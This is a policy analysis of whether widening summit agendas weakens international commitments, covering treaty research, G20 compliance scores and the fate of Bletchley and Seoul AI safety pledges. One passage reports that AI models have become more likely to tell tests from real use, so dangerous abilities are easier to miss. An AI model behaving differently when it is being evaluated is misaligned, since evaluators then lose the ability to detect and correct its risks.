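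Each group can formally draw on all five headings, and the first has the very broad task of addressing "specific challenges" in the field, but the choice of subjects narrows the work considerably. In March, several Western governments had suggested starting with ransomware and critical infrastructure. Russia and Iran wanted all member states to choose the topics by consensus. In July, some states, including Nicaragua and Venezuela, still objected that the chair had named the groups' leaders without a formal decision by all members.

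It is also unclear how much the groups can achieve. Their meetings are informal, so they can send draft recommendations to the plenary but cannot adopt anything. In Global Partners Digital's *Joint Multistakeholder Statement on the Objections to the Participation of Stakeholders* (2026), more than 30 organisations and experts hold that objections to stakeholders' participation do not apply to informal meetings, but Iran has said that the plenary's rules on participation cover the groups too. EU Cyber Direct points out that a permanent body also lacks the deadline that pushed earlier groups towards agreement.

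AI is the subject most likely to widen the agenda. Many delegates in July described it as a tool that speeds up attacks and makes them easier for people with few resources. But several states asked the forum not to repeat the AI governance talks elsewhere in the UN. López co-chairs one of those processes, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and this dual role could help divide the work or draw the two agendas together. Member states can create extra temporary groups by consensus at any time. The first review conference will decide how many thematic groups to hold over the following four years and what they will cover.

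## Does a wider agenda produce weaker commitments in general?

The UN cyber talks gained many participants but kept nearly the same headings. The G20, a group of large economies whose leaders have met regularly since 2008, has kept almost the same members, but its leaders made commitments on eight subjects at their first summit and on 22 at their 2024 summit. Adding either participants or subjects could weaken what governments promise.

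Researchers know more about how adding participants affects commitments than about how adding topics does. Larger groups may promise less when every member must accept the same terms, but this effect can disappear when members can accept different terms. There is evidence that adding a well-chosen issue helps governments reach an agreement, but little on whether the agreement then requires more of them.

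### Why high compliance can hide small promises

The worry about participants starts from an analogy by Downs and colleagues, who compare governments to under-rehearsed musicians choosing pieces they can already play. In a simple trade model that supports the analogy, two countries each charge tariffs of 100 percent. Both would gain if both cut their tariffs, but each could temporarily gain more by cheating. As the promised cuts get larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the shared benefit. The main deterrent is the threat to raise tariffs again in response.

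In their example, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, but even the threat of ending cooperation permanently cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. Governments that are reluctant to punish one another can therefore keep only small promises, though they will keep those very reliably.

Several famous agreements fit this account. SALT II, the American-Soviet arms treaty of 1979, let each side's nuclear arsenal grow by 50 to 70 percent. Most of the cuts in ozone-damaging chemicals under the Montreal Protocol came before governments ratified it. The Washington naval treaty of the 1920s demanded far more, and Japan and Italy built ships well over its limits. Downs and colleagues admit that some agreements from the end of the Cold War made deep cuts in weapons with little enforcement. But the Soviet Union was collapsing at the time, so it is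 hard to know how much of the reduction the treaties caused.

On this view, a large membership seems to be a disadvantage because it will include governments that often need to break a demanding rule. Without those governments, the others can set a higher standard and enforce it. In 1996 Downs and colleagues asked whether this trade-off between membership and strictness was real and answered, "We do not know." Two years later Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, argued that groups that start small and then grow tend to end up with deeper cooperation.

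Gilligan illustrates their argument with eleven states lined up from the most willing to the least willing. If all eleven choose a single policy by simple majority, the result is the one the sixth state prefers. If only the five most willing form the group, it is the one the third prefers. The rest can join later, once they have become more willing, but until then they do not have to do anything.

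### When members may accept different levels

Gilligan replies that the trade-off comes from assuming a single policy for everyone. If two states want a clean sea and a third does not, the first two gain nothing by polluting more to please the third. The third wants to keep its own pollution high but is happy for the others to cut theirs. A treaty can require large cuts from the first two and small cuts from the third, and all three will be better off.

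In a numerical example, four states would each emit 1 unit of pollution without a treaty and a fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. Each state would like the others to emit nothing. One of the four smaller emitters proposes a treaty.

- If all five join, the fifth cuts its pollution from 2 to 1.34, the other four together emit 0.84, and the total falls to 2.18.
- If the four leave the fifth out, it stays at 2, the four together emit 1.47, and the total is 3.47.

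The four committed states cut more when the reluctant one joins, because its cut gives them something worth paying for.

The history of some large agreements is consistent with this. The GATT, the post-war trade agreement, let members keep different tariffs, and its founders invited states widely and admitted highly protectionist ones such as India. The euro, by contrast, has one money supply for all its members, and European governments set strict conditions on budgets and inflation for joining.

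The model has two weaknesses. It assumes that one refusal from an invited state stops the treaty for that round, though Gilligan concedes that real treaties seldom work this way. Without that assumption, the fifth state would do better by staying out and benefiting from the others' cuts. The model also assumes that the cost of a state's cut doesn't depend on what its rivals do, which is reasonable for some kinds of pollution but less so for a technology on which countries compete.

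### A worked example

Suppose four states are negotiating restraint on a dangerous technology. State A will accept at most 9 units of restraint, B 8, C 7 and D 3. If the agreement must set the same requirement for every signatory, it can require no more than the least willing one will accept. A, B and C can agree on 7 units, but all four can agree on at most 3, so including D cuts the others' commitment by more than half.

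Whether that is a bad deal depends on D's share of the risk, so we weight each state's restraint by the share it causes. If D causes 70 percent of the risk and the others 10 percent each, an agreement without D scores 0.3 × 7 = 2.1, because D does nothing. An agreement with D scores 3.0, so the weaker text removes more risk. If D causes 10 percent and the others 30 percent each, the agreement without D scores 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 and the one with D still scores 3.0. The two agreements remove the same amount of risk when D causes four-sevenths of it, or about 57 percent.

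| Agreement | Restraint by A, B, C, D | Score if D causes 70% of the risk | Score if D causes 10% of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same level, without D | 7, 7, 7, 0 | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| Same level, with D | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Different levels, with D | 9, 8, 7, 3 | 4.5 | 7.5 |

The last row illustrates Gilligan's point that an agreement with different levels beats both of the others, wherever the risk lies. But it assumes that A will accept 9 units whatever D does. If A's companies would lose customers to D, or its army would lose an advantage, A might offer no more than D's 3. The other two countries might then follow, returning all four to the lowest common level.

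For a limit on training the most powerful AI models, the United States and China are probably each more like D in the column where D causes 70 percent of the risk. A country that builds no such models is more like D in the last column, where weakening the text to get its signature is not worthwhile.

### A test on 211 environmental treaties

In 2013, Bernauer and colleagues tested the supposed dilemma on environmental treaties that any country could join. They coded 211 treaties and protocols for features such as numerical targets, monitoring and aid, then counted how many countries had ratified each by 2006, which ranged from 1 to 180. Their statistical model controlled for each treaty's subject and for how long it had been open, since older treaties had had more time to gain members.

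| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | 30% fewer |
| Monitoring | No significant difference |
| Enforcement | No significant difference |
| Procedure for settling disputes | 29% more |
| Aid open to all members | 79% more |
| Aid for developing countries | 648% more |

Targets deterred some countries from joining, as the dilemma predicts, but monitoring and enforcement did not. Treaties that offered aid to developing countries had about seven and a half times as many ratifications as otherwise similar treaties without it. Bernauer and colleagues conclude that policymakers do not necessarily have to weaken a global treaty to get more members.

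The result for enforcement offers limited reassurance because the researchers could record only whether a treaty had an enforcement clause. They concede that most of these clauses may be nominal, and governments have no reason to resist a clause they don't expect to be enforced.

The figure for aid is also hard to interpret as cause and effect, because negotiators are more likely to offer aid when a problem requires poor countries to take part, and those treaties would attract many members anyway. Still, the effect was stronger among the poorest countries, as one would expect if the aid itself persuaded them. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases combined targets with a wide membership in another way, by setting numerical targets for only a specific group of countries. It had 109 ratifications in the data, compared with the 64 the model predicted.

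The study also measures how a finished text affects the number of members, whereas the question about summits is how the number of negotiators affects the text. Governments may have removed the demanding parts before ratification, and some negotiations fail completely. A similar dataset for biosecurity would omit the inspection protocol that the United States rejected in 2001, because there was never a treaty to ratify. Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge that the dilemma may exist at the bargaining stage, in which case their figures would understate how much specific targets deter governments.

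Research on trade agreements offers some evidence on that earlier stage. In *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov argue that large founding groups cooperate less deeply because their members' preferences vary more. Chacha and Nussipov expect no such trade-off in follow-up agreements. If that is right, a small group of countries could write a demanding text at a summit and let others join later, as New Zealand later joined the Bletchley Declaration.

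### Evidence that an extra topic helps

Issue linkage is the main reason to expect that more topics could strengthen an agreement. It is hard to test because lists of treaties include only successful negotiations. In *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, Poast (2012) addressed this problem for European military alliances by also collecting data on failed talks, then matching talks in which a government offered trade terms with similar talks in which none did.

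Between 1860 and 1945, adding an economic offer raised the probability of an alliance by 36 percentage points. Trade terms also made the resulting alliances more credible. In alliance talks between 1815 and 1859, however, trade terms had no positive effect. Linking issues in this way seems to work in some periods and not in others, even for one kind of treaty on one continent.

Poast's later book puts more weight on agreement about the main issue. According to reviews published by ISSF, an international security research forum, Poast argues that alliance talks usually succeed when governments agree on whom they would fight and how. If their war plans conflict, the talks will probably fail, especially when the governments have attractive alternatives. Poast studies two cases in detail, the failed talks between Britain and Germany in 1901 and the creation of NATO. Adding a topic may help governments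 that are already close to agreement, but it is a poor substitute for agreement on the main issue.

These studies measure whether governments signed and how credible their promises were, but not whether adding trade made the military promise more demanding. A government might offer lower tariffs to get an ally's signature and still accept a vaguer promise of military help.

### What the G20 has promised since 2008

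The G20 is the best available case of a summit series with a growing agenda and a stable membership. Like the AI summits, it has rotating hosts and produces political texts instead of treaties. The G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto reads each final text and counts the commitments that are collective, precise, about the future and politically binding.

The group then chooses a few priority commitments from each summit and looks for public evidence that each member acted on them. A member scores +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none, and the group converts the average into a percentage, so +0.40 becomes 70 percent. A summit would score 50 percent if every member only partly complied with everything, so the percentage is not the share of promises kept.

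The table combines figures from Kirton (2025), *The Substantial Performance of the G20's 2025 Johannesburg Summit*, with the breakdown by subject in Kirton (2026), *G20@20 Review's Recommendations and G20 Compliance*. The Rio score comes from the *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* by the G20 Research Group, which Kirton directs.

| Summit | Subjects | Commitments | Commitments scored | Compliance |
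|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 2008 | 8 | 95 | 10 | 77% |
| London, 2009 | 10 | 129 | 10 | 60% |
| Los Cabos, 2012 | 15 | 180 | 21 | 77% |
| Hamburg, 2017 | 21 | 529 | 43 | 65% |
| New Delhi, 2023 | 20 | 242 | 9 | 85% |
| Rio de Janeiro, 2024 | 22 | 174 | 13 | 70% |

Across all 19 summits from 2008 to 2024, the number of commitments and compliance are only weakly correlated, at about −0.2, and the correlation is almost zero without Hamburg. Hamburg supports the idea that long agendas dilute effort, because it had by far the most commitments and one of the lowest compliance scores. But London had the lowest score with only ten subjects, and New Delhi had the highest with twenty.

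Kirton compared subjects instead of summits and concluded that, on balance, more commitments go with better compliance. Macroeconomic policy had the most commitments (530) and the best score (81 percent). But development had 415 commitments and scored 68 percent, while terrorism had 49 and scored 77 percent. Even a clear pattern would be weak evidence about wide agendas, because it would show only that governments comply better on subjects they return to often, which would support concentrating on a few subjects equally well.

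Officials who have taken part are more critical of the long agenda. The *G20@20 Review Report* (2025), produced by South Africa's G20 Presidency at the leaders' request, assessed the first full cycle of presidencies using surveys, expert opinion and discussions among the officials who prepare the summits. According to the South African newspaper Business Report (2025), the review attributed a recent decline in the G20's effectiveness to geopolitical tensions, an overcrowded agenda and weak continuity between presidencies. The review recommended 13 priority subjects and suggested that work on culture, tourism and disaster risk did not make the G20 more effective.

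The compliance scores rose instead, averaging just under 70 percent for the summits from 2008 to 2017 and 77.5 percent for those from 2018 to 2023. The scores probably measure something other than effectiveness, though the officials may have been wrong about the trend.

### Why the scores say little about depth

Governments can raise a compliance score by promising less, a problem Downs and colleagues identified in treaties. Kirton judged that 70 percent of the 195 commitments at the 2025 Johannesburg summit were weak and unambitious. Leaders had mostly promised to continue what they were already doing at the same level. Such promises are easy to keep and have almost no depth.

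The research group has scored about 12 percent of all the commitments from the first 19 summits, and only nine of 242 in 2023, so a different selection could also change a summit's result considerably. The 2023 score may contain an error, since the published average of +0.90 would convert to 95 percent, not 85.

The short assessment period is another limit. For the Rio summit, the group looked at what members did between 20 November 2024 and 31 May 2025. A government can announce a programme within six months but can rarely finish one, so a promise that takes years to carry out may look the same as one that nobody intends to keep.

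Estimating the depth of cooperation requires comparing what governments do with what they would have done anyway. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the GATT and its successor, the World Trade Organization, separates what members agree on paper from the cooperation that follows, which it estimates by how much joint membership increases trade between countries. Nobody has a comparable measure for most of the subjects in a G20 text, from gender equality to cultural policy.

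The breakdown by subject shows dilution more directly, because it tracks the G20's founding subject, financial regulation. When leaders first met, during the 2008 financial crisis, 57 of their 95 commitments concerned it. In 2024 only two of 174 did. The fading of the crisis probably explains more of this decline than the wider agenda does, since governments had already agreed on many of the new rules for banks. The decline also does not closely follow the widening of the agenda. By 2013 the number of subjects had doubled to 16, and leaders still made 20 commitments on financial regulation. They made three a year later, but 19 at Hamburg, when the agenda was among the longest.

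The leaders' own attention is harder to expand. The Washington and Hamburg summits both lasted two days, but the final text grew from about 3,600 words to almost 35,000. The leaders in Hamburg cannot have discussed most of their 529 commitments in person, so their officials must have settled these beforehand. That may be adequate for routine cooperation, but it is a poor way to get a concession that only a president or prime minister can make.

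### From treaties to declarations

Downs and colleagues' warning applies even more strongly to summit declarations than to treaties. Endorsers face no penalty for ignoring a declaration, so a government can sign without intending to change anything. A long list of endorsers is therefore weak evidence that a text is demanding or effective.

Gilligan's optimism applies less well to summit declarations. A declaration can easily let countries accept different levels of restraint, and the Seoul pledges of 2024 let each company set its own thresholds for risk. But in Gilligan's model, each state cuts its pollution because the others do, and the states return to their old levels if one cheats. A typical declaration doesn't make one signatory's restraint depend on another's, so each can choose the level it would have chosen alone. The declaration then has no depth, however many sign it.

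The findings on environmental treaties apply only partly to summit declarations. Numerical targets may deter fewer countries from joining a declaration than a treaty, because ratifying a treaty usually involves a legislature and creates legal duties. Aid probably attracts countries to both, provided the money is real. A poor country has good reason to ratify a treaty with a fund behind it, but much less reason to value a voluntary initiative that may never receive any money.

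The evidence on linkage applies only when governments make one topic conditional on another. The alliance negotiators in Poast's study could refuse the whole deal if the trade terms disappeared. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention bargain similarly when they tie a mechanism for reviewing science to one for cooperation and aid. A host who adds jobs, energy and culture to a summit programme does not make any topic conditional on another. The longer agenda may attract more endorsers, but it gives them no reason to accept a stricter commitment on the original danger.

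## What happened to AI commitments on severe risks as the agenda widened?

At Bletchley Park in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024, governments and companies made promises about severe AI risks that outsiders could check. Companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to hold back models whose risks they could not control. Governments promised to work on thresholds for severe risks, support a shared scientific report and connect their AI safety institutes. All of this work was unfinished when the agenda widened in Paris in February 2025, so what happened to it afterward is better evidence of the effect of widening than the wording of the declarations.

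### What the companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, and four more joined later. Each had to publish a safety framework explaining how it will find, measure and limit severe risks from its models. Under the text that AGORA reproduces, a company must explain how it chose the thresholds at which it would call a risk intolerable, give examples of intolerable situations, and take advice on the thresholds from trusted bodies, including its own government where appropriate. It should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Companies may change their approach later if they announce the change and give reasons.

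The promise required more of some signatories than others. Anthropic had published a framework in September 2023, before any summit, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had theirs by the Seoul summit. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, describes these three frameworks as the inspiration for the commitments. The other 13 original signatories had to write new ones.

### Who kept the promise

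The deadline for publishing frameworks was the opening of the Paris summit on 10 February 2025. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and G42 published theirs in the ten days before it, which suggests that the deadline prompted them to publish. But The Midas Project (2025), a non-profit that monitors AI companies, judged that ten of the 16 original signatories had not publicly met every part of the promise. Its top grade was a B−, for Anthropic, and six companies got an F.

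Publication of frameworks then stalled. Twelve signatories had one by spring 2025, and METR, an American research group that evaluates advanced models, listed the same twelve in its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* at the end of the year.

| Signatories | Had published a framework by late 2025 | Had not |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |
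| Later four | Magic, Nvidia | 01.AI, MiniMax |

IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counted neither. All three Chinese signatories are in the last column, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) pointed out, and so is Mistral, the leading French developer. Asking the signatories to report in Paris would therefore have embarrassed Mistral, though there is no public evidence that this affected France's programme.

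The published frameworks are weaker than the Seoul text asked for. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so much of the shortfall comes from not adopting practices that at least one competitor already uses.

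Companies scored worst on thresholds. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" without a measurable definition. An outsider cannot tell when a company has crossed such a threshold. The scores cover what companies wrote, not what they did, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

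The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme AI risks, has more recent evidence. An independent panel of seven experts graded nine companies on material collected up to 3 June 2026. Seven of the nine had signed in Seoul, and two of those, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), still had no published framework. The panel gave these two an F and a D− for safety frameworks. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, which never signed, got the same two grades, so signing without publishing a framework had made no apparent difference to the panel's assessment.

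### Longer frameworks and looser promises

Some frameworks have improved. Google DeepMind extended its own to cover manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company. Meta added detail on how it identifies risks and promised to publish a specification of how its models should behave.

The most demanding promise in the Seoul text, to hold back a model that stays above the company's risk thresholds, has fared worse. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do.

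Anthropic's change is the best documented. Its policy used to imply that it would stop developing and deploying a model if it could not keep the risks acceptable. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, four days after the New Delhi summit ended, dropped that language. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research centre GovAI, lists the other main changes. Anthropic now recommends that the whole industry protect model weights from theft by hostile states, and no longer promises to do so alone. The company kept its existing safeguards and added a public list of non-binding safety goals and regular risk reports, which also cover some models it uses only internally.

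Anthropic justified the change by citing a collective action problem. It argued that if it paused while others continued, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. Williams and Freund largely accept this and think it is better for the company to be honest about the constraint than to make a promise it would not keep. They also worry that other companies will copy the retreat but not the new reports.

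Anthropic met the Seoul condition on openness. It published its reasons on the day it changed its policy (Anthropic, 2026), and the policy's changelog lists nine versions, the latest from July 2026. But the new policy is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to deploy, which has no exception for the behaviour of competitors.

### The governments' thresholds

Companies were to set their own limits, and governments were to decide when a risk becomes severe. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, issued as the Seoul summit closed, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said that countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe". In their own statement, the ministers were more cautious and said only that they aimed to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

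Researchers saw this as the summits' next task. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) calls the series a "natural venue" for such an agreement. In January 2025 the Future Society, a policy organisation, and its partners asked the Paris summit participants and the network of safety institutes for concrete thresholds, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

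Neither the Paris signatories nor the New Delhi endorsers took up the task of setting thresholds. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) noted that, as of January 2026, nobody had published an authoritative and generally accepted set.

Setting thresholds was also difficult. A threshold may describe what a model can do, such as helping someone without training produce a known pathogen. Evaluators can test for that, but experts disagree about how much a high score raises the chance of an attack. A threshold may instead state a level of risk, such as the yearly probability of an accident that kills a thousand people. Safety regulators use this kind of threshold in aviation and nuclear power, but frontier AI has no accident records from which to estimate the probability. The companies, which know their models best, have not solved this problem in their own frameworks.

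Some governments have since decided for themselves which AI risks are severe. California's law on frontier AI defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The Future of Life Institute reports that in June 2026, days after Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it on national security grounds. American officials had to judge the severity of the risk without a threshold agreed with other countries.

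### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at Bletchley supported a scientific assessment of advanced AI, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version came out in time for the Seoul summit, and the first full edition followed in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. About 100 experts worked on it, with advisers from around 30 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD.

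The report was poorly received in Paris. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, that the organisers relegated discussion of the report to a back room. A banner in the main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction".

Bengio and more than 100 experts nevertheless produced a second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, two weeks before the New Delhi summit. They reported that several companies had released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. They also found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which makes dangerous abilities easier to miss.

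The International AI Safety Report narrowed its scope as the summits widened their agendas. The 2025 edition had sections on privacy, copyright, the environment and market concentration. The 2026 edition concentrates on risks that emerge at the frontier of AI capabilities, although it still covers jobs and human autonomy. It has less political backing than the 2025 edition because the United States declined to endorse it, according to TIME. The New Delhi Declaration does not mention the report by name.

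The governments kept their promise to produce an assessment, and it became more focused, but they have made less use of it. A report on severe risks can inform decisions only if governments have decisions about those risks to make, and they had none to make at the Paris or New Delhi summits.

### The safety institutes change their names

In November 2024 governments launched the network of safety institutes that leaders had proposed in their Seoul statement of intent. It has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

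Two national institutes and their international network then dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute shortly after the Paris summit. Months later the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with a new duty to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. In December 2025 the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) reported.

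The British institute changed less than its new name suggests. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, notes that the institute said it would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. It narrowed its agenda by dropping ordinary harms and keeping the most dangerous ones.

Governments have changed the purpose they publicly state for the network. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* links the work to public trust, and trust to adoption and growth. The technical work continues. In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first joint guidance on testing, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes. The guidance covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable, and draw out a model's full abilities so that a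 test does not understate them. The members plan to work on AI agents next.

This guidance came more than two years after the statement of intent, which had also mentioned sharing information about models' risks and monitoring incidents. Any agreement on severe risks needs better testing methods, but they do not oblige a government or company to act on a bad result. The United States stayed in the network, though, under an administration that had refused to sign the Paris statement but could apparently support technical work without the word "safety".

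### The case that widening did the damage

RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, by Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet, makes the most direct criticism, that the Paris programme included no follow-up from the companies that had promised frameworks by then. Ó hÉigeartaigh adds that presentations on the frameworks took place in hotels around the city that outside organisations had hurriedly booked. Both articles argue for more attention to safety, and Campos belongs to SaferAI, which scored the frameworks, but the omission is a matter of record.

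The omission mattered because embarrassment was the only penalty for a company that missed the deadline, and the obvious place for it was a session where ministers heard what each company had done. Without that session, the eight companies that published nothing faced almost no consequences. The later pledges made in New Delhi did not fix this, since they concern usage data and languages.

Something similar happened to the threshold pledge. The Paris summit had no meeting where officials could present their work on it, and governments that had done none knew that nobody would ask.

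Anthropic said that it could not restrain itself unless competitors did the same. An international meeting can help by letting companies and governments make promises that depend on one another and then check that they are kept. By 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, all three would act only if companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on verifiable terms. They had not defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Those are questions for governments, but the summits had by then stopped addressing them.

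### What else changed at the same time

Other changes between the Seoul and New Delhi summits could also explain why attention to severe risks fell. The US government changed, states competed harder over AI, and far more money was at stake. If these were the real causes, attention should also have fallen in places where no summit agenda grew.

The G7 shifted its attention away from severe AI risks, though it still has the same seven member countries and AI is only one of many subjects its leaders discuss. In 2023 it produced a code of conduct for developers that covered tests for biological threats and for models that copy themselves. Its leaders' statement on AI in June 2025 never uses the word "safety". The main concerns in it are the load on power grids and the risk of missing out on the technology. Kraus found a similar shift at the Munich Security Conference, where companies signed a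 pledge on AI and elections in 2024. The pledge expired that year, and nobody tried to replace it in 2025.

Kraus also shows that the G7 was optimistic about AI from 2016 to 2018. This suggests that the concern of 2023 and 2024 was a peak that followed the surprise of ChatGPT, and that it might have faded under any agenda. The comparison with the G7 is imperfect because its leaders met four months after the Paris summit and may have taken their tone from it.

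The change of government in the United States mattered. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in The Times that the United States had told the French organisers not to mention existential risk, the environmental effects of AI or the United Nations. The signatories left out existential risk but kept the other two, and the United States still refused to sign. If The Times was right, the American objection partly explains why the Paris text doesn't mention existential risk.

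The American election of November 2024 cannot account for the French programme, because French officials had already planned their five-topic agenda. France had turned against strict rules a year earlier, when it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding obligations for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. Kraus connects this to Mistral, whose co-founders included a former French minister who warned that the Act could kill the company. France's wish for a competitive AI industry probably explains both its policy in Brussels and its summit agenda, so the wide agenda was partly a symptom of France's priorities.

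Two other pieces of evidence count against scope as the main cause of the companies' retreat. First, companies began falling short of their promises while the agenda was still narrow. By April 2024, three of the four leading developers had not given Britain's institute the early access to their newest models that they had promised at Bletchley, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Second, Anthropic's policy had an exception that let it lower its safeguards if a competitor raced ahead, and Williams and Freund note that the company first widened this exception in the policy's second version. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates that version to October 2024, before both the Paris summit and the American election. Of these causes, only competition was already present.

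Uneven compliance is also normal for voluntary pledges. Between 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made AI safety pledges to the Biden White House, outside any summit series. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, each scored at least 66 percent for compliance, while the other ten averaged about 41 percent. All six also published frameworks under the Seoul commitments. Compliance seems to have depended more on the kind of company than on the summits' agendas.

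### If the summits had stayed narrow

If France had kept Bletchley's agenda and given the Seoul signatories an afternoon to report, more of them would probably have published something, because the approaching deadline had already prompted five companies to act within ten days. The quality might also have improved a little, since ministers or journalists could have asked why so few thresholds were measurable. This would have been a real improvement, and France could have achieved it with almost no sacrifice while keeping all its other subjects.

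A government agreement on thresholds is less likely. Vice President Vance went to Paris to argue against caution, three weeks after the new US administration took office. Britain, Japan, Canada and the European Union might have published a proposal, but most of the leading developers are American. China had not endorsed the ministers' statement that contained the pledge.

Ó hÉigeartaigh disagrees about the American position, arguing that a narrow process on the most advanced models would threaten the Trump administration less than a wide one because it would not require regulation across the whole economy. Later events partly support him. The administration kept its testing centre in the international network, and it showed with its order to suspend Claude Fable 5 that it was prepared to restrict a model it considered dangerous. But it took that step alone, and its delegation in New Delhi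 rejected global governance of AI outright, so its willingness to control American companies is not evidence that it would accept a shared limit.

A summit series focused on catastrophic risk would also have needed hosts. France and India both wanted to host a meeting about growth and access, and it's possible that neither would have offered to host a narrower one. In that case, the alternative to a Paris summit with a wide agenda was a smaller meeting elsewhere, or none.

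The companies' promises to pause would probably have weakened even if the summits had kept a narrow agenda. To prevent that, governments would have had to persuade rival companies in the United States and China to accept equivalent limits, and nothing that governments signed at Bletchley or Seoul came close to that.

### Where the wider agenda did no harm

Paris and New Delhi drew far more endorsers than Bletchley, which defenders of the wider agenda can cite in its favor, but the later texts do not name severe risks. The 36 countries that signed in Paris but not at Bletchley endorsed the earlier work only indirectly, by commending the previous summits.

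A better argument for the wider agenda is that the summits have survived. They have hosts for 2027 and 2028, and governments that keep meeting can return to a subject they dropped, as members of the Biological Weapons Convention did with verification after two decades. This helps only if someone tries to bring severe risks back.

The most important development happened outside the summits, where lawmakers have turned safety frameworks into a legal duty. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must manage systemic risks, and they can show they do so by signing a code of practice. Signatories of its safety chapter must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. They also agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, which is close to the Seoul promise to hold back.

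California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it, according to Stelling and colleagues. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days under the California law and within 72 hours under New York's.

These laws draw on the companies' frameworks, which Williams and Freund call a foundation for regulation in the three main cases they cite. The Seoul summit helped by increasing the number of companies with frameworks from three to twelve, which made it harder to argue that the practice was unworkable. But its contribution was limited because the first frameworks predated the summits, and EU negotiators had already agreed on the outline of the AI Act in December 2023.

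Legally binding rules also have gaps. Mistral has signed the EU code but has not published a framework, which the code allows because it requires companies to send the document to an EU office, not to publish it. Meta declined to sign the code, though the Act still applies to it, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments have taken no public position on the code. Fining companies for breaking their own frameworks also gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic now keeps a separate compliance document for its legal duties, so it can change its voluntary policy without affecting them.

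### How much of the decline scope explains

The effect of widening differs from one commitment to the next.

| Commitment | Position in 2026 | Part that widening played |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | 12 of 20 signatories had done so at the last full count | Moderate: the deadline worked, but no summit pursued the rest |
| Hold back models that are too dangerous | Four leading companies had loosened the promise | Small: competition came first |
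| Government thresholds for severe risks | No agreed set, and no new deadline | Large for the silence, smaller for the failure |
| International AI Safety Report | Second full edition, without American backing | Small for the report, large for the attention it got |
| Network of safety institutes | Renamed, with its first joint guidance | Small: members' national policies changed first |

The wider agenda did the most harm to the two promises that fell due at a summit, because they needed time on the programme and the host gave that time to other subjects. The scientific report and the network of institutes had their own staff and timetables, so they continued, though they received less attention. The promise to pause depended on what competitors did, and no summit, broad or narrow, had bound them.

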